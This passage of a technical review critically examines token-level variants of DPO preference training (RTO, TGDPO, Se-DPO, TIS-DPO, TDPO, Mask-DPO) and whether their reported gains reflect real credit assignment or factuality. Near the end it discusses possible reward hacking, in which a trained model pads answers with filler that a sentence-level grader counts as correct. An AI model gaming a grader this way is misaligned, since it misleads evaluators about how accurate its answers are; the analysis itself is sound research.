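Their remedy, RC-DPO, adds a loss term that keeps the preferred answer fixed and trains the model to assign it a higher probability after sound reasoning than after reasoning from which the team has deleted visually important words. Averaged over four models, the share of image captions that mention at least one non-existent object was 33.3% before training, 31.6% after OPA-DPO and 21.5% after RC-DPO. RC-DPO also used different training pairs, which the team built by searching for good reasoning, so the added term can't explain the whole improvement. Removing that term hurt results more than removing either of the special ways of building pairs. This suggests that response-level labels had left information about the reasoning unused.

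### Ranking responses and locating errors

Defenders of implicit credit can reply that ranking unfamiliar responses is a different task from finding the error in a familiar kind of response. Razin and colleagues scored only complete responses, and Lin and colleagues found no overall disadvantage for the implicit reward on data like the training set. These findings don't rule out accurate token-level credit, because a reward can rank two responses wrongly and still give the lowest score to the token that contains the error.

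Suppose a true response has an unfamiliar opening that scores −0.30 and a correct year that scores +0.05, for a total of −0.25. A false response has a familiar opening that scores zero and a wrong year that scores −0.14, for a total of −0.14. The false response gets the higher implicit reward, even though the wrong year is its lowest-scoring part. A localization test would count the error as found, but it would also count the true response's harmless opening, which scores even lower than the error, as a false alarm.

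So a model that generalises weakly can still mark errors, but its marks could be hard to trust. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) gives another reason for caution, which applies even to familiar text. Training fits the implicit reward to labels on finished responses, but methods that score individual steps apply it to partial responses. Models that fit the labels equally well can disagree on those partial responses, as Models A and B do.

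## What do token-level versions of DPO add?

Token scores that are too unreliable to show a reader where the errors are might still improve training. Since 2024, researchers have proposed many versions of DPO that treat some tokens differently from others, and most reportedly perform better than ordinary DPO. Whether such a gain is evidence of implicit credit depends on where the token signal comes from. If a method uses only the log-ratios of a model trained on response-level labels, a gain suggests that the model learned something about individual tokens from those labels and that ordinary DPO did not fully use it. If the signal comes from another model or a special prompt, the gain may come from information already in that source.

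Many of these methods multiply each token log-ratio by a weight before adding them up. Let $r_{w,t}$ and $r_{l,t}$ be the log-ratios of the tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, and let $c_{w,t}$ and $c_{l,t}$ be their weights. The loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\sum_t c_{w,t}\, r_{w,t} - \sum_t c_{l,t}\, r_{l,t}\right)$$

Ordinary DPO gives every token a weight of 1. A weight of 2 doubles the push a training step gives that token. A sentence mask takes its weights of 0 or 1 from factual labels, whereas the methods below are meant to find useful weights without such labels.

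### Using DPO's scores as rewards

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, tested the log-ratios as rewards for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model with DPO and freezes it. It then trains a second model with PPO, which receives a reward at every token instead of only at the last:

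$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The first term is the frozen model's log-ratio, and the second penalises the model in training for drifting from the reference model. The last token also gets a score from a small explicit reward model, which helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

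Zhong and colleagues support the design with a proof about search. In their example, each of three positions has two possible tokens, which makes eight possible responses. A learner that gets only whole-response scores has to try all eight to be sure of finding the best. A learner that gets a score for every token needs at most four tries, because one low-scoring opening rules out every response that begins with it. But the proof assumes the learner gets the true token scores, while RTO has to estimate them from response-level labels.

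The experiments used a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model and preference pairs from UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, RTO won 27.0% of comparisons and DPO won 17.4%, after a correction for answer length. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token-level rewards, because RTO also writes new responses during training and uses an extra reward model. The team's other runs are more informative because the only difference between them is when the learner receives the DPO reward. The table also includes style-corrected results from Arena-Hard, a similar test with more difficult requests.

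| Version | When the learner receives the DPO reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | At every token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| Semi-RTO | At the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| DDPO | At the end of the response | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| RS-PPO | At every token, with the total subtracted at the end | 27.5% | 19.2% |
| PPO | Never | 19.5% | 16.2% |

RTO, Semi-RTO and DDPO give a response the same total reward, so the differences between them must come from when the reward arrives. In RS-PPO, the DPO rewards cancel over the whole response, so only the explicit reward model's score remains. This is potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policy is best. RS-PPO still beat ordinary PPO by eight points on AlpacaEval 2, although the PPO run used a larger explicit reward model. The log-ratios apparently gave the learner useful information about unfinished responses.

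This is good evidence that the signal exists, but it doesn't show that the signal is accurate for individual tokens. Moving the reward from the end of the response to the end of each sentence produced about four-fifths of the gain from rewarding every token on Arena-Hard, and a little under half on AlpacaEval 2. A useful control would divide the same total reward equally among the tokens. If that worked as well as RTO, the benefit would come from frequent rewards, not from how DPO distributes the credit.

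### Training DPO a second time

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, put the log-ratios back into the DPO loss. They train one model with ordinary DPO and use its log-ratios, written $\hat{r}$, to set the weights for a second run:

$$c_{w,t} = 1 + \alpha\, \hat{r}_{w,t} \qquad\qquad c_{l,t} = 1 - \alpha\, \hat{r}_{l,t}$$

Here α is a positive constant. Extra weight goes to tokens in the chosen response that the first run made more likely, and to tokens in the rejected response that it made less likely.

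Suppose α is 0.5 and the first run produced Model A from the Apollo example. In the rejected response, "1968" has a log-ratio of −0.139, so its weight is 1.07, while the weight of "It" is 0.995. If the first run had produced Model B, the weights would be 1.07 for "It" and 1 for "1968". The second run strengthens the first run's assignment of credit whether or not it was correct.

The method also does less to suppress false statements than its description implies. If a wrong date in a chosen response has a log-ratio of −0.139, its weight is 0.93. Because that weight is positive, the token's own term in the update still makes the wrong date more likely, at 93% of the usual strength, whereas Zhu and colleagues write that training would progressively lower the probability of such a token.

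In the TGDPO experiments, each model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and an automatic scorer picked the best and worst to form a preference pair. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the PairRM scorer, TGDPO had a win rate of 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.7% for DPO, and 34.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 30.4%. Across all four combinations of model and scorer, TGDPO beat DPO by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard.

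The weights seem unlikely to explain these gains. In the PairRM experiment, the first run used β = 0.01 and the second used α = 0.5. If the first run made a token in the rejected response ten times less likely, the token's log-ratio, multiplied by β, was only −0.023, and its weight was 1.012. A weight of 1.5 would require the token to become less likely by a factor of $e^{100}$. By the published formula, then, almost every weight should be within a few per cent of 1, which makes the loss nearly the same as ordinary DPO at the second run's β of 0.1. Yet ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 won only 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, nine points less than TGDPO, so the DPO and TGDPO runs may have differed in some way other than the weights.

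Zhu and colleagues also took the weights from that weaker DPO model. TGDPO scored almost the same, 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and again 34.3% on Arena-Hard. They interpret this as robustness to the quality of the token scores, but it could also mean that the scores hardly matter.

Another experiment with TGDPO suggests that the source of the token scores can matter. The scores came from either DPO or SimPO, a variant that averages log-probabilities over a response's length and needs no reference model. Both runs started from a model with no previous preference training. TGDPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.8% with DPO's scores and 26.9% with SimPO's. The runs also used different values of α and β, so the source of the scores may not explain the whole gap.

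Unequal weights also weaken the link between the loss and the theory. In ordinary DPO, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. With different weights, each position has its own version of this term, and these generally don't cancel. Zhu and colleagues drop the remaining terms because the logistic function always increases, so the same changes to the model raise the preference probability with or without them. This is true for a single pair, but in a whole dataset the remaining terms affect how strongly each pair influences the shared parameters, so dropping them can change which model is best.

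### Credit that moves during training

Zhao and colleagues' method, Se-DPO, also uses DPO's log-ratios but recalculates the weights throughout a single training run. They argue that fixed weights go out of date because training keeps changing which tokens have large log-ratios. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ordinary DPO on 2,000 examples and tracked 200 others. Only 56% of the tokens in the top fifth by size of log-ratio early in training were still there late in training. In a separate run with Se-DPO, they ranked tokens by assigned weight instead, and the top fifths at the early and final checkpoints overlapped by 33.6%. Random selection would give an overlap of 20%.

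Of the tokens ranked in the top fifth by log-ratio early in ordinary DPO training, 44% are no longer in the top fifth late in training. Zhao and colleagues take this instability as a sign that the misplaced emphasis on punctuation in earlier work came from insufficient training, and they note that the rankings stabilize as training continues. But any training run comes to resemble its final checkpoint as it approaches it, so stable rankings don't show that the top-ranked tokens are the right ones.

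Se-DPO's weights come from a calculation about noise. Suppose each log-ratio equals a true token reward $r^*_t$ plus independent random error with variance $\sigma^2_t$. To keep the signal at a fixed total strength with as little noise as possible, the weights should satisfy

$$c_t \propto \frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

For example, a token with a true reward of 0.2 and an error variance of 1 should get half the weight of a token with a true reward of 0.1 and an error variance of 0.25. Since the true values are unknown, Se-DPO uses the size of the current log-ratio in place of $|r^*_t|$ and the reference model's entropy at that position as a guide to the noise. A very small neural network turns these two numbers into a weight, and Se-DPO then rescales the weights to average 1 in each response.

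This rule ignores whether a log-ratio is positive or negative. Suppose most tokens in a chosen response have log-ratios close to zero, but a false date has a log-ratio of −0.14. Other things being equal, Se-DPO's formula gives the date more weight than its neighbours, so training pushes harder to make it more likely. TGDPO's formula gives the date less weight than its neighbours. Both papers report better results than DPO, so a higher win rate doesn't show which method gave the date the right credit.

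Se-DPO's loss also doesn't match the objective it is meant to represent. Zhao and colleagues define credit as $\beta/\beta_t$, where $\beta_t$ is the strength of the penalty at one position, so more credit means a weaker penalty. Putting their formula for the token reward into the Bradley–Terry model multiplies each log-ratio by $\beta_t/\beta$, the inverse of the credit, but their loss multiplies it by the credit itself. The loss may still work well as a rule of thumb, because a larger factor gives the token a larger push, but the theory of variable penalties doesn't support it.

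Se-DPO's reported gains are the largest in this group. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and preference pairs chosen by a scorer called ArmoRM, it raised the win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.2% to 43.3% on Arena-Hard. A version that calculated the token weights once and froze them reached 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 38.3% on Arena-Hard. In a test on a smaller model, Se-DPO lengthened training by only about 7%.

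Zhao and colleagues take this as support for updating the weights as the model trains. But they froze the weights after a warm-up of about 4% of training, when the log-ratios had barely moved from zero. The result therefore shows that very early scores are of little use. They didn't test frozen weights from a finished DPO model, like those TGDPO uses.

The gains can also depend on the length of the warm-up. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 28.8% on Arena-Hard with the default setting. Removing the warm-up or extending it to 20% of training lowered the score to between 22% and 23%, slightly below ordinary DPO's 23.2%.

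### Turning DPO into a teacher

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, use the DPO-trained model as a teacher. They prove that maximising the DPO reward, with the usual penalty for drift, is equivalent to matching a particular set of next-token probabilities at every position. The teacher's logits are

$$z^*_t = \frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\, z^{\text{dpo}}_t + \left(1 - \frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\right) z^{\text{ref}}_t$$

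where $\beta_0$ is the constant from DPO training and β sets the penalty in the new stage. If the two are equal, the teacher is simply the DPO model, and the second stage has nothing new to teach. If $\beta_0$ is twice β, the teacher goes further in the direction that DPO took. Suppose that, after "It landed in", the only candidates are 1969 and 1968, and DPO lowered the probability of 1968 from 20% to 5%. The teacher would then give it about 1%. The same arithmetic would exaggerate a harmful change just as much.

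Zhang and colleagues compare two DPO models, instead of comparing one with the reference model, because Lin and colleagues had found that implicit rewards generalise less well than explicit ones. They train the second model on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They report that the ratio between the two models generalises better than the ordinary DPO reward. This may be because some side effects of DPO, such as squeezing, affect both models and partly cancel in the ratio. AlignDistil also adjusts how far the teacher extrapolates at each position.

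Zhang and colleagues report better results than existing methods on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, another chat test with a model as judge. Training also converged faster than in versions with a single reward for each response or each token. A token reward applies only to the token the model wrote, while a teacher provides a target for every token the model could have written in its place. So the improvement may come from this richer target as well as from better credit assignment.

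### Signals from other models and prompts

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, calculate weights from a pair of models, one biased toward good responses ($\pi^+$) and one toward bad responses ($\pi^-$):

$$c_t = k \exp\left(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}\left(\log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, L,\, U\right)\right)$$

The clamp limits the log of the ratio to the range from $L$ to $U$, so no single token dominates. The constant $k$ sets the overall scale, and μ is positive for the chosen response and negative for the rejected one. Suppose $k$ is 1, μ is 1 or −1, and $\pi^+$ gives a true date three times the probability that $\pi^-$ does. If the clamp leaves this ratio unchanged, the date gets a weight of 3 in a chosen response and one third in a rejected one. DPO would then push the date up more strongly when it appears in a chosen response and down more weakly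 when it appears in a rejected one, which is what factual training needs. This works only if $\pi^+$ favors the date because it is true.

Liu and colleagues justify the weights with importance sampling, a standard way to use data from one distribution in place of data from another. They imagine an ideal dataset in which every token has the same expected reward, so treating tokens equally is reasonable. Real data lack this property, and the weights are meant to correct for the difference.

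Liu and colleagues tried three ways to build the two models. The first gives one model contrasting prompts that ask for desirable and undesirable responses. The second fine-tunes one copy on chosen responses and another on rejected ones. The third trains one copy with DPO and another with DPO on swapped labels, as AlignDistil does. They report that TIS-DPO beat other methods in tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation, and that the third way of building the models worked best.

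The most successful form of TIS-DPO gets its weights from DPO models trained on response-level labels, so it uses no outside signal. This supports the idea that such labels contain information about tokens that an ordinary DPO run doesn't fully use. Weights that come from prompts depend instead on what the model already knows. A model may recognise harmful language well when a prompt describes it, but a prompt asking for truthful answers won't help it spot a false birth year if it doesn't know the right one.

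According to Zhao and colleagues, T-REG also relies on prompts: it prompts a model to evaluate itself, then uses the resulting token-level signal to regularise the token rewards. This could fill a gap, because ordinary DPO does not constrain how reward is divided among tokens. But a better division would be evidence that the prompted judgments are useful, not that DPO assigns credit well by itself.

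### Attention and gradients

Token weights can also come from a network's attention, the mechanism that sets how much the network draws on each earlier token. Zhong and colleagues describe a method by Chan and colleagues that uses attention to divide an explicit reward model's final score among the tokens. Attention-weighted DPO applies the same idea to the log-ratios, so tokens with more attention count more in the loss.

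Attention indicates which tokens influenced the network, but not whether they made the response better or worse. In a rejected biography, the network might attend strongly to every date, true or false. DPO would then penalise all the dates more heavily, even though only the false ones made the biography worse.

Gradients can distinguish between tokens that attention would treat alike. In GAW-PO, described earlier, Dutulescu and colleagues use gradients to soften the penalty on rejected tokens that support chosen responses. The average gain was only one point, but the method beat random and uniform weights. This is better evidence that the choice of weights matters than a larger gain without such a control would be. However, the weights mainly protect text that resembles chosen responses, so they could protect false statements that resemble those responses as well as true ones.

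Another option is to learn the weights. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025), which derives several DPO variants from a common formula, describes SparsePO as learning sparse masks over the token rewards and the drift penalties. SparsePO learns these masks through the preference loss, so the choice of which tokens to keep is still trained from one label per response, not from labels on individual sentences.

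### Token-level terms without token-level judgments

The method with the most literal name, Token-level DPO (TDPO), does not judge individual tokens. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model at every position:

$$D(y) = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

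If $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin, the basic version of the loss, TDPO1, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO1}} = -\log \sigma\left(m - \beta\left[D(y_l) - D(y_w)\right]\right)$$

The KL divergence at a position is computed over the entire vocabulary. In the earlier example, where two tokens went from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.22 whether the response contains the token that gained probability or the one that lost it. The added term therefore measures how much the model's probabilities changed at each position, regardless of which token appears there. "Token-level" refers to this sum over positions, but the labels still apply to whole responses.

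The TDPO1 loss falls when the model stays close to the reference model on rejected responses, but as a side effect it also falls when the model drifts away from the reference model on chosen ones. The TDPO paper reports that TDPO1 tends to increase drift on chosen responses. A second version, TDPO2, adds an adjustable constant that controls this drift more tightly.

In the paper's experiments on IMDb film reviews, both versions achieved more reward than DPO for the same amount of drift. The effect on chat tests is less clear. Zhu and colleagues found TDPO within about one point of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four of their main setups. Zhong and colleagues found that TDPO beat DPO by 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 after correcting for length, but had no advantage on Arena-Hard after correcting for style. Zhu and colleagues may have underestimated TDPO, because they used the settings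 they had tuned for DPO and set the scale of the extra penalty to only 0.01.

A method can also weight tokens by position alone, regardless of their content. Zhu and colleagues describe D²PO, which multiplies each token's log-ratio by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the token's position. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the 200th token has only about 13% of the first token's weight. A date near the end of a biography would then count for little, whether true or false.

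### Better credit or better regularisation?

Several of these methods share an experimental setup, which makes their results easier to compare. The table shows results from Zhu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on pairs chosen by ArmoRM. The first two score columns are win rates without a length correction. In MT-Bench, a language model scores each answer out of ten.

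| Method | Source of the token weights | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | None | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | None | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| TDPO | None, but a drift term at each position | 41.3% | 36.7% | 8.0 |
| Se-DPO with frozen weights | Log-ratios from early in training | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | Log-ratios from a finished DPO model | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
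| Se-DPO | Current log-ratios and entropy | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

We would expect this order on Arena-Hard if DPO's log-ratios contain useful information that becomes clearer during training. TGDPO and Se-DPO use no new labels, so their gains can't come from extra information about the responses. However, the scores for DPO, SimPO and TGDPO are identical in the two papers. Zhao and colleagues may have copied them from the earlier paper instead of repeating the runs, in which case small differences in setup could explain some of Se-DPO's lead.

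On MT-Bench, by contrast, ordinary DPO scored highest and Se-DPO lowest. Zhao and colleagues attribute Se-DPO's low average in the PairRM experiment to reasoning, coding and mathematics, where it scored between 3.9 and 4.6. It scored above 9 in writing, role-play, the humanities and science. Answers are easiest to check in the three categories where Se-DPO scored low, so a method that had learned to find errors should have done well in them.

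Win rates are a weak test of factual accuracy. Automatic scorers chose the training pairs, and language models judged the results on overall quality. A judge could prefer a biography for its clear structure and rich detail even if some of the details were invented. In the ArmoRM experiment, Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 21% longer than DPO's. Its win-rate advantage of roughly nine points remained after a correction for length, so verbosity alone doesn't explain it. But nobody checked whether the extra text was true, and none of the results for TGDPO, Se-DPO or RTO includes a count of correct and incorrect claims.

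Even a real improvement could come from steadier training rather than better credit assignment. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 30.7%, about where the model had started, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. They think token rewards explain the difference by helping separate good tokens from bad ones, but a loss that is less prone to overfitting would produce the same pattern.

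One of Se-DPO's two inputs, the reference model's entropy, is the same whichever response wins, but Zhao and colleagues found that it also carries useful information for setting the weights. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reducing noise at uncertain positions, without identifying which tokens were right.

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tried shuffling the weights among the tokens of a response, which would keep the weights' overall spread but remove any information about which tokens deserve credit. The strongest evidence comes from two smaller comparisons, the RTO runs that changed only the timing of the reward and GAW-PO's test against random weights. Together they make it likely that response-level labels produce some usable information about individual tokens that ordinary DPO doesn't fully use. They don't show that this information distinguishes true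 statements from false ones.

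## Does masking false sentences still improve factuality?

Unlike the chat tests in the last section, the Mask-DPO experiments measure how many statements are true and false. Gu and colleagues ran the comparison needed to test claim (c) by training one model with a sentence mask and another without it on the same preference pairs. On new questions, 77.5% of the masked model's sentences were correct, against 68.4% for the unmasked one. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from better credit assignment, because a mask also changes how strongly the loss acts on the remaining sentences, and the model that labelled the training data also graded the answers.

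### From 32 answers to a masked loss

The training set has 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. The 177 test questions are about other topics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each training question, sampling each token from the 40 most likely.

The sentence labels come from another language model. *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model of the same name to check answers one sentence at a time. The model first determines whether a sentence contains a checkable fact. If so, it extracts the relevant passage from a reference document and compares the two. It then labels the sentence as no fact, no hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable. Mask-DPO treats the first two labels as correct and the other two as false. On a test set with human-checked labels, ANAH-v2 labeled 89.6% of sentences correctly, compared with 87.0% for GPT-4.

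Gu and colleagues paired the best and worst of the 32 answers by their share of correct sentences. They dropped a pair if the two answers were the same, if the chosen one had no correct sentence or if the rejected one had no false sentence. Let $R(s)$ be the log of the ratio between sentence $s$'s probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. Let $T_w$ be the set of correct sentences in the chosen response and $F_l$ the set of false sentences in the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

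$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{s \in T_w} R(s) - \beta \sum_{s \in F_l} R(s)\right)$$

Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each test question from the untrained model and kept the best, and 76.3% of the sentences in those best answers were correct. They picked the chosen responses in much the same way, so about a quarter of the sentences in the chosen responses were probably false, and the mask removes those.

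Masked sentences stay in the model's context. If the second sentence of a chosen response is false, training does not directly make that sentence more likely, but it still teaches the model to write the third sentence after it. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), which trains models that describe images, criticises Mask-DPO for masking text without fully considering the effect on learning. In its own experiments, the choice of context mattered a great deal, even though the loss did not include that context.

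The labels are also coarse, since each covers a whole sentence. The masked model's test answers averaged about four sentences and, by a separate count, 24.5 claims, or roughly six claims per sentence. In the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova, born in 1934, was the first woman in space," only the birth year is wrong. If ANAH-v2 labels that sentence false, the mask removes both claims from training when the sentence is in a chosen response, and training makes both less likely when it is in a rejected one. Within each sentence that the mask keeps, every token has the same multiplier, as in ordinary DPO. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that sentence labels are not fine enough. Their loss would work with labels on clauses or phrases, but they know of no labeller that provides them.

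### How certain is the gain?

Gu and colleagues used FActScore as a second evaluator because ANAH-v2 had already helped build the training pairs. They also trained the same Llama model with FactTune, an earlier method that uses ordinary DPO but selects the pairs by FActScore. The table shows the results on the 177 test questions. The pooled column is the average number of correct claims per answer divided by the average number of claims per answer. The reported scores differ, probably because they average the precision of each answer, which gives short answers as much weight as long ones.

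| Model | Correct sentences, ANAH-v2 | FActScore, as reported | FActScore, pooled | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.2% | 19.4% | 21.8% | 27.2 |
| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7% | 24.4% | 30.5 |
| DPO with ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4% | 23.4% | 23.1% | 24.7 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% | 24.5 |

The mask adds 9.1 points on ANAH-v2 and 2.1 points on the reported FActScore. Across all the test answers, the masked model wrote about 709 sentences and the unmasked one about 653. If the sentences were independent, the standard error of the first gap would be

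$$\sqrt{\frac{0.775 \times 0.225}{709} + \frac{0.684 \times 0.316}{653}} \approx 0.024$$

That is 2.4 points, so the gap would be nearly four standard errors wide.

But sentences in the same answer are not independent. A model with little information about a topic will probably get several of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. If the correlation between sentences in an answer is 0.3, the standard error rises to about 3.3 points. At the extreme, if the sentences in each answer are either all right or all wrong, it is about 4.7 points, and the gap is just under two standard errors.

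The nine-point gap is probably real, at least as measured by ANAH-v2. Both models answered the same questions, so a hard question tends to lower both scores and affects the gap less. The scores are averages over five replications, although the paper doesn't report how much these varied. When Gu and colleagues trained masked models on two random halves of the data, the models scored 70.6% and 71.1%, which suggests that results don't vary much between training runs.

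It is also large compared with the effect of more data. A masked model trained on one question per topic, a third of the full set, reached 69.0%, about the same as the unmasked model trained on all the questions.

The FActScore gap is much less certain. Suppose the standard deviation of precision across answers is 20 points, a plausible guess for scores that average about 25%. The gap between two independent sets of 177 answers would then have a standard error of 2.1 points, as large as the gap itself. Using the same questions for both models would lower the standard error somewhat. But when all claims are pooled, the gap shrinks to one point, and FactTune scores slightly higher than Mask-DPO.

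### A mask also changes the strength of training

The two runs differ both in the sentences they train on and in the weight they give to the sentences they share. The ordinary DPO margin is $k+h$, where $k$ comes from the sentences that the mask keeps and $h$ from those it removes. Ordinary DPO multiplies the gradient of every kept token by $\beta\sigma(-k-h)$, while masked DPO multiplies it by $\beta\sigma(-k)$. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives this change for masks on single tokens, but it applies equally to sentences.

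Suppose a pair has 20 sentences, each of which has added 0.1 to the margin so far, and the mask keeps 12 of them. The ordinary margin is 2.0 and the multiplier is 0.12β. The masked margin is 1.2, so the multiplier is 0.23β, nearly twice as large. For the masked margin to reach 2.0, each kept sentence has to contribute 0.167 instead of 0.1. In this simple case, the mask has the same effect on the strength of training as cutting β by 40%.

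But if ordinary DPO has already learned to make false sentences less likely, even in chosen responses, $h$ may be negative. Removing a negative $h$ raises the margin, which weakens the gradient on the remaining sentences. Without measuring $h$, we don't know whether the masked run trained more or less strongly than the unmasked one.

β and the learning rate can strongly affect DPO. Gu and colleagues trained for three epochs with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and a batch size of 64, but their paper doesn't state β. Saini and colleagues tried three values of β for DPO and trained for one epoch with a learning rate ten times lower. Mask-DPO and the unmasked baseline shared the same settings, which may have suited Mask-DPO better. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary DPO lost most of its gain when training went on too long, while their weighted version kept its gain. A similar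 effect could have widened the gap between Mask-DPO and its baseline.

A mask can also change the balance between the two responses. In the earlier example, where the chosen response has eight true sentences and the rejected one has six, the mask keeps eight sentences from the chosen response and four from the rejected one. This gives twice as many upward pushes as downward ones, whereas ordinary DPO has ten of each. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) treats this kind of imbalance as a problem in itself. Its method randomly drops tokens from the longer response so that both responses contribute the same number of terms to the loss.

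The best control would remove the same number of sentences at random from each response. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes such a run, or one with a rescaled β. The appendix does include three other versions of DPO, all with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model and ANAH-v2 as the grader:

| Method | What it changes | Correct sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | 68.4% |
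| DPOP | Discourages a fall in the chosen response's probability | 67.1% |
| TDPO | Adds a drift term at each position | 71.0% |
| SePO | Trains only on tokens selected by a DPO-trained model | 58.5% |
| Mask-DPO | Drops sentences by their factual labels | 77.5% |

If the mask worked mainly by protecting the text of chosen responses, DPOP should have helped too, but it scored slightly below DPO. The comparison is imperfect because DPOP protects the false sentences in those responses as well as the true ones. TDPO, which uses no sentence labels, reduces the mask's lead from 9.1 points to 6.6.

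A mask can greatly affect chat performance even when it contains no information about truth. Saini and colleagues removed the most frequent tokens, such as "the" and commas, from the DPO loss for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose the tokens by frequency alone, without considering which response was better. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 50.4% without masking, 48.2% with about 25 token types masked, 53.1% with about 50, and 42.7% with about 100.

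Masking 50 types chosen at random gave a win rate of 50.2%, almost the same as DPO, but this doesn't control for the amount of text removed. The 50 most frequent types made up 36% of all tokens in a related set of responses, while 50 random types would probably account for very few, since most types in a vocabulary are rare. Win rates don't measure factuality, but these differences are large enough that the mask's whole gain can't be attributed to better labels without a control that removes the same amount of text.

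### The labeller as grader

ANAH-v2 both labelled the training sentences and graded the test answers. If it accepts certain kinds of false statement, choosing the best of 32 answers favours those statements, training makes them more common, and the test counts them as correct. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe their result as "somewhat exaggerated".

The comparison with FactTune helps show how much the labeller matters. FactTune and the unmasked run both use ordinary DPO but select pairs with different labellers. Changing from FActScore to ANAH-v2 labels raised the ANAH-v2 score by 11.6 points but the reported FActScore by only 0.8, and the pooled FActScore fell by 1.3. A model trained with a grader's own labels evidently gains far more on that grader than on another. Gu and colleagues emphasise that both reported scores improved and take this to rule out reward hacking,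 in which a model exploits a grader's weaknesses. But even when both scores rise, one could still overstate the improvement.

The mask's gain carries over better, at 9.1 points on ANAH-v2 and 2.1 on FActScore, but its size still depends heavily on the grader. The mask cut the share of false sentences on ANAH-v2 from 31.6% to 22.5%, a relative reduction of 29%. On FActScore, it cut the share of unsupported claims from 76.6% to 74.4%, a relative reduction of less than 3%.

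One possible reason is that ANAH-v2 counts sentences without facts as correct. An answer with three true sentences and one false one scores 75%, and adding "I hope this helps!" raises the score to 80%. Ordinary DPO does little to encourage such filler if it is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, because the increases and decreases in its probability cancel. Mask-DPO prevents this cancellation because it keeps filler in the chosen response, where training makes it more likely, and masks it in the rejected response, where training would have made it less likely.

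The paper's one printed example shows some sign of this. When asked what a hei-tiki is, the original model described a Māori pendant, carved from greenstone and traditionally worn by women. The reference document supports both details. After masked training, the model left them out and added an introductory line, a summary and a closing hope that the answer had helped.

By a rough estimate, filler is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two models' scores. The masked model wrote 56 more sentences than the unmasked one but slightly fewer claims. If all 56 were filler, removing them would lower the masked model's score from about 77% to 75%, which still leaves a gap of almost seven points. Filler could explain more of the difference if it also replaced factual sentences.

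Label errors also limit what a mask can do, though perhaps not by much. If ANAH-v2 mislabeled one in ten true sentences and one in ten false ones, the mask in the eight-against-six example would still remove about 90% of the wrong pushes, but it would also discard about 10% of the right ones. The bigger concern is that the errors aren't random, since a model can learn to exploit a consistent mistake.

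### Shorter biographies

The biography test avoids the overlap between labeller and grader. Gu and colleagues asked the models trained on ANAH questions to write 183 biographies and graded these with FActScore alone. The counts are averages per biography.

| Model | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Reported FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% |
| FactTune | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% |
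| Mask-DPO | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 23.6 | 31.6 | 40.5% |

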